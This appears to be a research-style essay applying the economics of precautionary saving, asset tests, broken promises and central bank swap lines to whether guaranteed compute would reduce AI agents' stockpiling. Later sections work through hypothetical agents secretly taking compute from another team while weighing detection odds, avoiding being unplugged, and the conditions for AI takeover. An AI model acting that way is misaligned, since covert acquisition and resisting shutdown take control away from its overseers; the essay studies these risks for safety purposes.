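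Other studies have mostly found small effects or none. Han and Wu (2026), in *Income vs. Asset Tests in the Safety Net*, describe the evidence as mixed. They cite Sullivan (2006), who also found no relationship between cash welfare limits and household assets, and Pirog and colleagues (2017), who found no consistent relationship for food stamps. Ratcliffe and colleagues (2016) did find an effect on bank accounts. In a report from the same research project, *Asset Limits, SNAP Participation, and Financial Stability*, McKernan, Wheaton and colleagues (2016) found that when states relaxed or abolished the asset test for food stamps, people on low incomes became 3 percentage points more likely to live in a household with a bank account and 2 points more likely to live in one with at least $500 in the bank. They detected no effect on having $2,000 in the bank, total liquid assets, wealth outside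 the home or vehicle ownership.

The results were probably weak in part because most people had savings well below the limit. Hurst and Ziliak calculate that over 90 percent of welfare recipients in 1994 had less than $500 in liquid assets. A mother with $200 in the bank can already save another $800 under a $1,000 limit, so raising it to $2,000 makes no immediate difference to her. This suggests that the exact limit was not what kept her savings so low, though welfare may still affect her saving because the guaranteed income may reduce her need for a reserve.

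People may also respond to what they believe the rules are. McKernan and colleagues note that some families wrongly assume that any bank account disqualifies them, while others stay away because they would have to document their savings. This could explain why relaxing the test affected small bank balances, which the rules already allowed, but not balances of around $2,000, where the limit applied. An AI agent could make the same mistake. If its instructions make help depend on its own resources but don't specify how much it may keep, it might needlessly give up a small, useful reserve.

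Timing may also explain part of the disagreement. Families can spend their savings within weeks to stay below a new limit, but those on low incomes need years to build savings up. Savings might therefore respond faster when limits fall, as most did in the period Powers studied, than when they rise. Nam (2008), in *Welfare reform, asset limits, and financial asset accumulation among low-income households*, found some support for a slow response to the 1996 reform. The earlier a state had raised its limit, the more likely welfare recipients were to have a bank account and to build up financial assets.

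Raising the limit can even reduce saving, because it extends the guarantee to people who previously had too much money to qualify. Han and Wu estimate that relaxing the food stamp asset test raised eligibility by 2.5 percentage points among households without elderly or disabled members. A newly eligible household can keep its savings and still get help in a bad year, so it needs less savings. But a household just under the old limit can now save more without losing benefits. If both kinds of household respond, the average change in saving could be close to zero even though the limit affects many people.

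Gamble's (2025) MIT thesis, *Asset Limits, Savings Behavior, and Welfare*, reports that single mothers without a high school diploma held 75 cents less non-housing wealth for each $1 increase in the asset limit for cash welfare. Gamble argues that more generous public insurance reduced their need to save. But the effect seems too large for a group whose members mostly have very little wealth to spend down. The estimate also comes from a fairly simple comparison of states over time, so other changes in those states could have affected it.

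In *Asset Testing in Social Transfer and Welfare Programs in High-Income Countries*, Valetto and Marx (2025) reviewed 22 studies from the United States and the European Union and concluded that asset tests frequently discourage saving. But they only included studies published between 2014 and 2024, which leaves out work by Powers, Gruber and Yelowitz, Hurst and Ziliak, and Sullivan. Han and Wu's description of the evidence as mixed seems fairer. There is reasonably good evidence that an asset test can increase the effect of a guarantee, as it did with Medicaid, but much less evidence that raising a low limit by $1,000 or so leads poor households to save more.

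In many countries, a household loses all its benefits once its savings pass a fixed limit. Valetto and Marx favour reducing benefits gradually instead, as Belgium does. Belgium ignores the first €6,000 of savings and treats the rest as if it produced a yearly income, at a rate of 6 percent up to €12,000 and 10 percent above that. A household with €10,000 is treated as having an extra €240 a year, so it loses only a little help. A provider of compute could similarly reduce an agent's extra allowance slightly for each unit it already holds.

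### How much saving a guarantee displaces

Households kept most of their savings in all of these studies. The largest estimated reduction in private saving, for workers' compensation, was about a quarter. Households kept saving partly because each programme covers only one kind of loss. Medicaid pays for an operation but not for the rent after someone loses a job, and people also save for things that no insurance covers, such as a house. An AI agent promised extra compute might likewise keep storing passwords if it expected to lose access to a tool.

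Crowding out is incomplete even for old age, which nearly everyone expects and plans for. Gruber and Yelowitz cite an earlier estimate that each dollar of future Social Security pension reduces people's own savings by 45 cents, compared with the 25 to 32 cents they found for Medicaid.

The percentages from different studies are hard to compare because those for Taiwan and workers' compensation measure how much families save over a period, while those for Medicaid and unemployment insurance measure how much they have accumulated. Suppose a family with $10,000 in the bank has been saving $1,000 a year and now saves $900. Its saving has fallen by 10 percent, but its wealth is still growing. Researchers testing AI agents would also have to measure the two separately, since a guarantee could slow an agent's acquisition of resources without making it give up any it already has.

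The effect also depends on how large the guarantee is compared with what people own. The Medicaid estimates imply that eligible households had roughly $10,000 of wealth on average, so $5,111 of covered medical costs equaled about half their wealth. For a family with $500,000, the same coverage would equal about 1 percent of wealth, and we would not expect the family to change its saving much. Medicaid could therefore have a substantial effect on poor households and almost none on the country's total wealth. By the same reasoning, a modest promise of compute should matter most to agents that control few resources.

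People also give up protections other than savings. *Health Insurance and Households' Precautionary Behaviors*, a companion study of Taiwan by Chou, Liu and Hammitt, found that national health insurance led families to save less and buy less private accident insurance. The national insurance had no significant effect on whether husbands or wives went out to work, which could also have protected a family against medical bills.

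## Why a doubtful guarantee leaves reserves in place

Households may also keep some of their savings because they don't fully trust a guarantee. The freelancer earns 100 this year and will earn either 100 or 20 next year. She saved only 12 when she was certain the government would raise a bad year's income to 60. Suppose she now thinks there is a 10 percent chance the money won't come.

### How much saving a little doubt restores

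Let q be the promise's reliability, as she judges it. In a bad year she now has an income of 60 with probability q and 20 otherwise, so her condition for the best amount of saving becomes:

1/(100 − s) = ½ × 1/(100 + s) + ½ × [q/(60 + s) + (1 − q)/(20 + s)]

The table gives the solutions. Precautionary saving is again the difference between the two columns before it.

| Reliability (q) | Saving | Saving if certain of the average | Precautionary saving |
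|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 15 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 |

A perfectly reliable promise reduces her saving by 17. A 10 percent chance of default restores about 3 of that, or roughly a sixth. The share is larger than a tenth because a default would come when she has least. With savings of 15, she can spend 75 in a bad year if the government pays and 35 if it doesn't, so an extra unit is worth more than twice as much to her after a default.

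Doubt has an even stronger effect on her precautionary saving, which nearly doubles when q falls from 1 to 0.9. If she expects the government to keep its promise half the time, the promise reduces her total saving by 6, but 5 of that is because she is richer on average, so her precautionary saving barely falls.

An asset test makes her less sensitive to small doubts. If she expects the asset-tested floor of 60, her first unit of savings helps her in a good year or after a default, so it is worth 0.005 + 0.025 × (1 − q), compared with 0.01 if she spends it today. She therefore saves nothing until she thinks the chance of default is above 20 percent.

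This changes if a bad year brings no income at all. If the government then defaulted and she had no savings, she would have nothing to spend, and under logarithmic utility the first unit would be infinitely valuable. She therefore saves something if there is any chance of default, even with the asset test. She saves about 1 if that chance is 1 percent and about 8 if it is 10 percent.

The harm from running short matters as well as the odds, though nobody treats a loss as infinitely bad. If an AI agent weighed risks as the freelancer does, it might rely on a promise of compute that was 80 percent reliable when the worst outcome was finishing late. If running out would erase all its work, the agent would have reason to keep a reserve even if the promise were 99 percent reliable.

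### Why a provider might break its word

A provider may be unable to help, most likely when many people ask at once. It may also help too late, or attach conditions that the claimant can't accept. And some people won't ask, because asking would make them look weak.

Even a provider with plenty of money can have a reason to break its promise once people have relied on it. Economists call this time inconsistency. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) define a policy as consistent if the policymaker makes the best choice in each period, taking everyone's past decisions as given and expecting later choices to be made the same way. The best plan made in advance is often inconsistent by this definition.

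Suppose the government promises the freelancer a top-up only because it wants her to spend more this year. If she believes the promise, she spends 88 instead of 71. When the bad year arrives, paying her 40 can't change what she has already spent, so the government keeps the money. If she foresees this, she ignores the promise and saves 29. The government then doesn't get the extra spending it wanted, even if it would have been willing to pay 40 for it.

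The same problem can be written as two conditions. Let W be the government's measure of success, p the payment and s her saving. In simplified form, the best payment to promise in advance satisfies:

∂W/∂p + ∂W/∂s × ds/dp = 0

The second term is the benefit of changing her saving by changing what she expects. Once the bad year arrives, her saving is fixed and the government only considers the first term:

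∂W/∂p = 0

The two conditions give the same answer only if the promise doesn't affect her saving or the government doesn't care how much she saves. The conditions can differ even when the government isn't short-sighted because, as Kydland and Prescott point out, policymakers can take the whole future into account and still have no reason to consider how their choices affected decisions people have already made.

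Governments, for example, use patents to promise inventors a temporary monopoly and encourage their work, but once an invention exists, everyone else would be better off if anyone could copy it.

Time inconsistency can also make people doubt a promise to withhold help. In Kydland and Prescott's other example, a government says it won't build flood defences for houses on a flood plain. People build there anyway because they know the government will protect the houses once they exist. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that people judge such statements by what policymakers did after earlier floods, and that only a binding rule would be credible.

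So the freelancer should ask what the government will want when the bad year comes. If it cares about her welfare, it will probably pay. Likewise, a company that gains when an AI agent finishes its task has a reason to supply the missing compute, but a company that made the promise only to discourage stockpiling has no such reason once the agent has gone without reserves.

### When public health care is poor

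Italy's public health service covers everyone and generally treats hospital patients for free, but the quality of care varies widely. In *Health Care Quality and Economic Inequality*, Jappelli, Pistaferri and Weber (2004) asked whether people save more where care is poor. Very few older Italians had private insurance, so most of those who wanted better treatment had to pay for it themselves or travel to another province.

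A 1993 survey asked people to rate public health care in their city from 1 to 10, and Jappelli and colleagues averaged the scores by province. The scores were generally higher in the north. They were also higher where more women had been screened for breast cancer, which suggests that the scores reflected more than local differences in how readily people complain.

To isolate health risk, Jappelli and colleagues studied 2,950 households headed by retired people, whose pensions don't fall when they get ill. They estimated each person's chance of being in very poor health from age, education, income and province. They then tested whether people at higher risk saved more, and whether this depended on the quality of local care.

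Health risk was associated with more saving where care was worse. The main estimates imply that a 2 percent chance of very poor health adds 3.7 percentage points more to a person's saving rate in a province that scores 3 for care quality than in one that scores 7.

The overall effect of health risk is less certain. Jappelli and colleagues calculate that the average saving rate would fall by 2.9 percentage points if health risk disappeared. But in their main estimates, higher risk goes with more saving only in provinces that score below about 3.9 for quality of care. Elsewhere it goes with less saving, which their theory doesn't predict. When they leave income out of the health forecast, higher risk goes with more saving up to a score of about 8. In every version, the link between risk and saving is stronger where care is worse.

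The comparison is between people within the same province, so general differences between north and south can't explain the result. But people at high risk tend to be older and less educated, and in the south such people might save more for other reasons, such as supporting unemployed children.

A low score also doesn't show which part of the service people distrust. Jappelli and colleagues describe an extreme case in which treatment comes so late that it no longer works. The patient has technically received the promised treatment but still needs savings. Similarly, a promise of more compute within a day is useless to an AI agent whose task is due in an hour.

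### Foreign reserves after the Asian crisis

Governments also have to choose between holding a reserve and relying on a backstop. When foreign investors suddenly withdraw their money, a country needs dollars to repay its debts and support its currency. It can draw on its central bank's foreign-exchange reserves or borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which pools money from its members and usually requires borrowers to change their economic policies.

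In 1997 and 1998, a shortage of foreign currency set off a severe financial crisis in Asia that hit Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand hardest. Many people in the region thought the IMF had mishandled it. In *International reserves and swap lines*, Aizenman, Jinjarak and Park (2010) report that developing Asia's reserves grew from $202 billion (13 percent of the region's GDP) in 1990 to $3,371 billion (40 percent) in 2008. They attribute part of this growth to lost confidence in the IMF and note that this loss mattered whether or not the criticism was fair.

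A rival explanation is that governments wanted to help their exporters. A central bank that buys dollars with its own currency keeps that currency cheap, which makes the country's exports more competitive, and accumulates reserves as a side effect. China accounted for more than half of the region's reserve growth but was not among the five countries hit hardest.

Aizenman and colleagues cite earlier research that found both motives at work, and they doubt that anyone can fully separate them. A cheap currency helps a country earn the dollars it wants for a crisis.

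The size of the reserves suggests that precaution was not the only motive. A common rule of thumb is that reserves should cover all foreign debt due within a year. By the end of 2008, the ten largest holders in developing Asia all met this standard, some by a wide margin. But the rule may be too lenient, since residents can also move their money abroad in a crisis. Distrust of the IMF probably contributed to the build-up, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

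### Whether swap lines replaced reserves

South Korea entered the 2008 financial crisis with the world's sixth-largest reserves. Its central bank spent about $60 billion defending the currency, with little success. Markets calmed only after the bank agreed a $30 billion swap line with the US Federal Reserve, which took effect on 30 October. Under a swap line, a foreign central bank exchanges its own currency for dollars, lends the dollars to its banks, and later reverses the exchange at the original rate.

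A promise of $30 billion therefore seems to have done more than spending twice as much. The government also guaranteed $100 billion of its banks' foreign debt, which may have helped, though market pressure continued after that announcement.

Even so, Aizenman and colleagues thought swap lines could replace reserves only to a limited extent. South Korea's line was due to expire after six months, and although the Federal Reserve extended it twice, nobody could be sure it would be available in the next crisis. They thought this doubt might lead the country to build up more reserves.

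Most countries also couldn't count on getting a swap line at all. The Federal Reserve offered $30 billion each to only four emerging economies (Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea), and the most important criterion was how much American banks had at stake there. If having large reserves also makes a country more likely to get a line, the prospect of one could even encourage it to accumulate more.

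Stigma may have discouraged countries from using their swap lines. Brazil and Singapore never drew on theirs. Aizenman and colleagues suggest that governments want access to a swap line but worry about how it would look to use it. The two countries may also have had enough dollars already.

Asian governments tried to build their own backstop, the Chiang Mai Initiative, and in 2009 they agreed to expand it into a shared pool of $120 billion. But a country could draw only 20 percent of its allowance without an IMF programme, so access to most of the money still depended on an institution that many of these governments distrusted.

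The pool was also small for a crisis that affected the whole region, since South Korea alone had spent half that amount in 2008. The Federal Reserve can't run out of dollars because it can create them. A company that promises compute to AI agents is more like the regional pool, since it can't create more processors during a surge in demand.

The Federal Reserve let its temporary swap lines lapse in February 2010 but revived some of them that May. In 2013 it gave permanent lines with no set limit to the central banks of Canada, the euro area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, it quickly restored lines to other countries. Ding, Lewis and Zeng (2025), in *Intermediated Dollar Lending of Last Resort*, argue that this record amounts to a broad commitment, even towards countries without a permanent line.

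Ding and colleagues also found that before the swap lines existed, each extra dollar of dollar-denominated debt in a country went with about 55 cents more in its central bank's dollar reserves. Afterwards it went with only 5 cents more, which was not statistically different from zero. We would expect this if central banks came to rely on the Federal Reserve, but the researchers don't claim that the swap lines caused the change. The global financial crisis also changed banking regulation and borrowing, and some countries already had very large reserves.

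Between 2012 and 2024, foreign governments and central banks held a roughly constant dollar amount of long-term US government bonds, while private foreign investors' holdings grew rapidly. So a weaker link with debt also doesn't mean central banks sold their holdings.

Access to swap lines is still uneven. *Cherry-Picking in Central Bank Currency Swaps* (Goda, Mühlich and colleagues, 2024) compiles data on 194 countries to study why some get swap lines and others don't. Central Banking's *Swap lines with PBoC outnumber those with ECB by factor of three* (2026) reported that one central bank in its survey had complained of limited access to dollar swaps.

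Even countries with permanent swap lines now have some doubts. Asia Times cites a Reuters report from March 2025 that European central bankers were discussing how to manage without the Federal Reserve's lines. The concern was political, since the Federal Reserve had not missed a payment or run short of dollars.

In *Trump turned the dollar into a foreign policy tool*, Bove (2026) describes a warning from researchers at the Peterson Institute for International Economics that governments will reduce their exposure to the dollar if emergency lending becomes political. The US Treasury had already offered $20 billion to Argentina, whose president is an ally of Donald Trump. The warning is a forecast about countries' total demand for dollars, not just their reserves. A government that stopped trusting the swap lines might stockpile dollars as a precaution or try to reduce its need for them.

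### Lasting effects of hard times

People can stay cautious long after conditions improve. Malmendier and Shen (2024) found in *Scarred Consumption* that Americans who had lived through periods of high unemployment later spent significantly less than others with similar incomes and jobs, and accumulated more wealth.

In a 2019 version of the paper, Malmendier and Shen found that past unemployment made people more pessimistic about their finances but did not predict their actual future income, which suggests that these people did not simply have worse prospects. In the paper's simulations of lifetime saving, neither borrowing limits nor lasting damage to earnings produced the same pattern.

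Another possible explanation is that naturally frugal people happened to live through more bad years. Malmendier and Shen addressed this in their 2018 version by following the same households over time, and the effect remained. Households with more experience of high unemployment were also more likely to use coupons and buy cheaper products.

Malmendier and Shen think people learn about risk largely from what they have lived through, which would explain why an economic shock affects younger people more. Two bad years are a fifth of a 10-year working life but only a twentieth of a 40-year one, so they should change a younger worker's expectations more.

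The people studied had experienced bad times, not broken promises, so this evidence doesn't directly measure trust in a guarantee. But if people learn from broken promises in the same way, a provider that has let them down may have to be reliable for years before they reduce their reserves. This fits the slow recovery of trust in the IMF, though export policy makes that case hard to interpret.

An AI model that failed many training tasks for lack of compute might similarly keep acting as though shortages were likely, even after its developer had made compute plentiful. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model under different levels of scarcity and then promising them all the same access to compute.

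### What would make a promise credible to an AI agent

An AI agent would first need evidence that the provider had kept its promise before. Suppose it starts with no idea how reliable the provider is, so it treats every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, after n kept promises and no broken ones, it should put the chance that the provider keeps the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). That chance reaches 90 percent after 8 kept promises and 99 percent after 98.

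The record should also include times when many agents needed help at once. If the provider kept all 98 promises when it had processors to spare, the agent would have learned little about what happens when demand is high.

The agent also needs to know about this record. Many language-model agents begin each task with no memory of earlier ones, so a provider could keep its word thousands of times without changing what the agent expects. Developers could give the agent a lasting memory or let it consult a log of past requests, including how long each one took and which ones the provider refused. A log kept by someone other than the provider would be more convincing than a statement in the agent's instructions that the provider always delivers, since an unreliable provider could write the same statement.

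To measure how much such a record matters, researchers could make the same promise to several groups of agents, show each group a different history of kept and broken promises, and compare how much they held in reserve. If a long record of kept promises made no difference, the agents might be ignoring the evidence or holding resources for reasons other than precaution.

A good record is still not enough if the provider's interests might change. The provider could make refusal harder by setting processors aside and having software release them to any agent that meets published conditions. But a provider that controls the software can rewrite it, and an agent can't take the provider to court. A stronger commitment would put the reserved processors under another company's control, with a contract that prevents the provider from taking them back.

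## Which AI objectives create a precautionary motive

A promise of resources, even one the agent fully believes, will shrink its reserve only if the agent was holding that reserve in case it ran short. Whether an agent has this reason to hold a reserve depends on what it is trying to achieve, and an AI agent may have a different kind of preference from the freelancer's.

We can compare objectives using an AI agent that receives 100 units of compute in this period and will receive either 100 or 20 in the next, with equal chances. Fair insurance would guarantee it 60 units in the next period, the average of the two outcomes. A free top-up would raise its supply to 60 if it would otherwise receive 20.

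### The same gamble under five objectives

Like the freelancer, an agent with logarithmic utility would save 29 without insurance and 20 with it, so 9 of the 29 is precautionary.

Under quadratic utility, by contrast, the agent has no precautionary motive. Suppose it would ideally use 200 units in each period, and the harm from falling short is the square of the shortfall. If it saves 20, it uses 80 now and either 120 or 40 later. An extra unit is then worth 240 now and an average of 240 later (either 160 or 320), so the agent gains nothing by saving more. With insurance, it would use exactly 80 later, when an extra unit would again be worth 240. It therefore saves 20 with or without the gamble, and insurance doesn't change its saving. A free top-up would still cut its saving to 10, because the top-up gives it more resources overall.

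An agent with linear utility values every unit equally, however many it has. If stored compute earns any return, perhaps because the agent can lend it out, a patient agent of this kind saves all 100 units, whether or not it is insured. It would save just as much if it knew exactly what would happen in the next period, so the saving is not precautionary, though it may look like extreme caution.

An asset test can deter saving, though. With an asset-tested floor of 60, an agent that saves nothing can expect to use a total of 180 units (100 now, then either 100 or 60). If it saves everything, it can expect to use 160 plus the return on its savings. It therefore saves nothing unless the return is above 20 percent.

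Many AI agents have a single job to finish. Suppose the job needs 60 units next period and the agent has no other goal. A bad period would leave it 40 short, so it sets aside 40. Saving 39 would be no better than saving nothing. If a backstop is certain to supply the missing 40, the agent sets aside nothing.

Slight doubt about the backstop can lead the agent to keep its whole reserve again. If the backstop is 90 percent reliable, the agent succeeds 95 percent of the time with no reserve and 100 percent of the time with a reserve of 40. An agent that cares only about success and gives up nothing by saving therefore keeps all 40. The freelancer reacted much less to the same doubt, saving 15 instead of 12. But the agent's response depends heavily on giving up nothing by saving. If it could use the 40 units now for something worth a tenth as much as success, it would keep them only if it thought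 the backstop was less than 80 percent reliable.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train a fifth objective into language models, the utility function u(x) = −e^(−αx), where x is the agent's wealth and α is 0.01 per dollar. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent dislikes a given gamble equally however rich it is. Its prudence by Kimball's measure is also constant and equal to α. With a coefficient of 0.01 per unit of compute, an agent that really had this utility would save 24 units without insurance and 20 with it. Insurance would eliminate its precautionary saving, but a bigger budget in both periods would not reduce it. These saving results are inferred from the formula, since Dhoot and colleagues tested choices between gambles and did not test saving.

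| Objective | No insurance | Fair insurance | Free top-up to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 29 | 20 | 12 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | 24 | 20 | 11 |
| Quadratic | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Linear, with a positive return | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One task that needs 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Prudence and satiability are separate properties. A preference is satiable if a limited amount of something satisfies it almost completely. The quadratic agent has no use for more than 200 units per period, but it isn't prudent. The logarithmic agent is prudent but not satiable, because each doubling of its compute adds the same amount to its utility. Insurance would remove its precautionary saving, but the agent would still want more compute whenever compute was cheap. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion is both prudent and satiable. If its risk aversion is 0.01 per dollar, its first $1,000 brings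 its utility almost to its upper limit.

The consequences of running out of resources can matter as much as an agent's utility function. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* models agents whose run may end once they exhaust their resources. This threat can make a rational agent more cautious, or more willing to gamble, than the person it works for would want. For example, the linear agent would normally save nothing if stored compute lost a little value. But if its operator will end the project when supply falls below 30, and the agent values the project's future at 500 units, it will save just over 10 to survive a bad period. A promise to keep the project running would remove that reason to save.

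### Training an agent to be cautious

If developers could choose an agent's objective, they could choose one that makes it stockpile less when its access to resources is guaranteed. Thornley and MacAskill (2026) argue in *Risk-Averse AIs* for training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, mainly so that a misaligned system would prefer a modest, likely payment to a risky rebellion. Such a system would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100.

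Dhoot and colleagues tried to produce this preference by describing a character. They wrote lists of 8 to 13 first-person statements, including one that money and compute have steeply diminishing value "for me". They then trained the model, without showing it the list, to respond as a copy of itself did with the list in its instructions. The training data covered 960 open-ended situations, from personal finance to sharing out research compute, but left out the multiple-choice gambles they used as their main test.

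The training made models more risk-averse, but to varying degrees. Some altered versions of the test, for example, placed the decision inside a longer piece of work or replaced numbers with words like "likely". On the altered versions, the best character-trained Qwen models made the target choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the same models trained directly on the standard gambles. On Gemma models, direct training worked at least as well as character training. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down close gambles that it should have accepted.

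In all four models, character training also increased the preference for immediate rewards. An impatient agent saves less for any purpose, so a developer who measured only reserves might mistake impatience for a weaker precautionary motive.

It's also unclear how far a trained preference generalizes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained models on low-stakes choices. According to Dhoot and colleagues, the resulting caution carried over only partly to much larger payoffs. If the same were true of prudence, seeing a guarantee reduce an agent's small reserves of compute might not help us much in predicting what the agent would do with a chance to acquire a great deal.

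### Why more resources usually help

The best-known arguments about AI and resources don't depend on prudence. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully unless people design them carefully. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that wants to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and more money would buy chess books and tutors. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks to get these resources.

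The robot's motive is mostly direct use, as with the system that calculates digits of pi. Omohundro doesn't discuss insurance, but his argument implies that guaranteeing the robot resources in a shortage would barely reduce how much it acquired.

He also thinks such systems will seek resources early, partly to use them for longer and partly to stop others from using them. A guarantee wouldn't make up for the games the robot would miss by waiting. But if the robot was hurrying because there might be nothing left later, a guarantee could give it less reason to hurry, provided it covered the amount the robot expected to need.

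The clearest precautionary behaviour in his account is a form of self-protection. A system will store copies of its data in different places so that no single accident destroys everything. An operator who kept reliable backups could make many of the system's own copies unnecessary. But the robot also has reason to avoid being unplugged, and backups held by the person who might unplug it would offer little protection against that.

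Omohundro says AI systems will tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts that tendency. A disadvantage to acquiring them can be enough. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery.

### Enough, but never certain

Limited goals may not be as safe as the milk example might suggest. Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even an agent with a limited goal may be unsafe. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* summarise his argument using an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. It will never find it best to stop, because once it seems to have ten, it can still do a little better by becoming more certain that there are ten, and it may build ever more infrastructure to do so.

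Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it has miscounted, and each check halves that chance. The first check raises its probability of success by half a percentage point, the second by a quarter of a point, and so on. The gains soon become tiny but never reach zero. If the agent loses nothing it cares about by checking, it will check forever. If it loses a thousandth of the value of success with each check, it will stop after three.

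The task agent that keeps 40 units to raise its chance of success from 95 to 100 percent is doing a milder version of this, but it is uncertain about its supply, so a reliable enough guarantee would satisfy it. The paperclip agent is uncertain about its own count and would use unlimited compute only to keep checking. A guarantee therefore needs to address what the agent is uncertain about. For the paperclip agent, a count by someone it trusted would help more than extra machines.

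Developers could also change the goal. If the task agent treated a 99 percent chance of success as good enough, it could give up its reserve once the backstop was 98 percent reliable. A deadline would also help, since an agent whose only goal is to have ten paperclips at noon gains nothing by checking them at one o'clock. It might still check repeatedly until noon unless checking had some downside.

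### What the agent could do instead

An agent can have some reason to take resources even when taking them isn't its best option. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that discussions of instrumental convergence often blur this distinction, and that his own earlier work did too.

He sets out three kinds of conditions that an AI must meet to seek power in dangerous ways. First, it must act by making and comparing plans, including plans that involve going rogue. Second, it must care about results far enough ahead that it has time to acquire power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra machines, however useful they would be. Third, it must prefer its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option.

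Besides the odds of success, the last comparison depends on how satisfied the AI would be without going rogue, how much it values the prize, how much it dislikes what it would have to do, and how much it wants to avoid failing. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with about an even chance of getting away with it. She would also have to lie and then live on the run. If she likes her job and her salary, she has less to gain from the theft.

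Carlsmith's framework shows where a backstop would affect an agent's decision, though it is not about insurance. Suppose the task agent can't save compute but could secretly take 40 units from another team's machines. It must decide whether to take them before it knows how much compute it will receive. It has an 80 percent chance of going unnoticed, but its operator will cancel the task if it is caught.

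Taking the compute gives the agent an 80 percent chance of success. Waiting gives it a 50 percent chance without a backstop and 95 percent with a backstop that is 90 percent reliable. Waiting is better whenever the backstop is more than 60 percent reliable. So a promise can be too weak to make the agent give up a free, permitted reserve but still strong enough to make stealing worse than waiting. If the agent is also averse to stealing, an even weaker promise is enough.

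The linear agent is much harder to deter. Suppose it faces the same opportunity and will lose its whole supply next period if the operator notices. With an average supply of 60, it can expect 60 if it is honest and 80 percent of 100, or 80, if it steals. A free top-up raises these figures to 80 and 96, so it still steals. Its guaranteed supply would have to average more than 160 before it stopped stealing.

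Carlsmith notes that the comparison changes if an AI could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Fear of failure then hardly matters, and the AI can probably find a method it doesn't mind using, so it only has to prefer the result of a takeover to its best alternative. If the task agent could take the 40 units with no chance of failure, a 90 percent reliable backstop would no longer stop it, because 100 percent is better than 95. A guarantee seems most useful while theft is risky for the agent, which is also when other safeguards work best.

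### How much we can predict without knowing the goal

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to express arguments like Omohundro's mathematically. In their model, extra resources never hurt an agent, so it takes any it can easily get unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to.

Tarsney reaches a more qualified result. He imagines an agent whose goals are drawn at random and defines power, roughly, as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or to make them more or less likely. If one option lets the agent do everything another allows and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. Money, energy and compute may expand its abilities in every direction, in which case it will almost certainly want them and accept at least a small risk to get them.

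However, most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so an agent's goals matter. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a random agent will prefer. In a version of his example with ten possible outcomes, the agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

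Suppose an agent can either rule out one outcome or make one more likely. If it likes every outcome but one, it should rule out the bad one, which guarantees a good result. Making a good outcome more likely would give it only a 92 percent chance of a good result. If it likes just one outcome, it should make that one more likely, because this gives it a 25 percent chance of getting what it wants, compared with 11 percent if it rules out another outcome.

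Guaranteed access to resources mainly rules out bad outcomes, so it should matter more to agents that are satisfied with ordinary results. This extends Tarsney's argument and is not a claim he makes. An agent that regards every ordinary result as a failure has little to lose in a bad period. It wants resources because they might produce something exceptional.

Tarsney thinks the case for power-seeking is stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would help with nearly any goal. But he allows that the agent might still decline if it could already expect very good results or if seeking power had serious drawbacks. A dependable guarantee of resources could provide those good results for an agent with modest aims. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be of relatively little use for predicting behaviour in a world of many competing agents,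 where seeking power is risky and rules out other things worth having.

Gallow, who also assumes random desires, is more sceptical. He finds no general reason to expect an agent to choose resource acquisition more often than not. He does find a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. A reserve and a reliable backstop both leave less to chance, so the first bias gives the agent no obvious reason to prefer compute of its own. The second gives it more reason to, because a provider may help with only some of the things the agent might decide to do.

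Random goals may be the wrong starting point. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that these models assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. We want to know what will happen given the goals that developers are likely to choose. Many of those goals are limited jobs with deadlines, closer to the task agent's goal than to the chess robot's. But a developer can train a system to pursue a different goal from the one they intended.

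Thorstad also distinguishes seeking some power from seeking enough to disempower humanity. Precaution usually explains seeking the smaller amount of power. The task agent never needs to hold more than 40 units, and no plausible fear of running short on an ordinary job would require it to control a country's power grid. A guarantee is therefore best suited to preventing modest stockpiles. The worst scenarios mostly involve objectives that more resources would always help achieve, or agents that expect people to obstruct them.

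### Agents that cannot foresee what they will need

In the examples so far, the agent knows the odds and can work out its best choice. Real agents have limited time and computing power, and they may not know what they will need or how much of it.

Uncertainty about future events can create a demand for general-purpose reserves. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) describes two people travelling to an airport by bus, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. The money gives that traveller a kind of power, which the paper defines as being able to reach a goal despite unexpected events. Chess players similarly control the centre of the board early in a game because they can't foresee every move but know that a strong position will probably help.

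An agent on a short, familiar task may not need much flexibility, just as someone making a sandwich doesn't need it when the ingredients are already in the kitchen. On a long project, an agent could reasonably collect permissions and tools that it has no specific plan to use.

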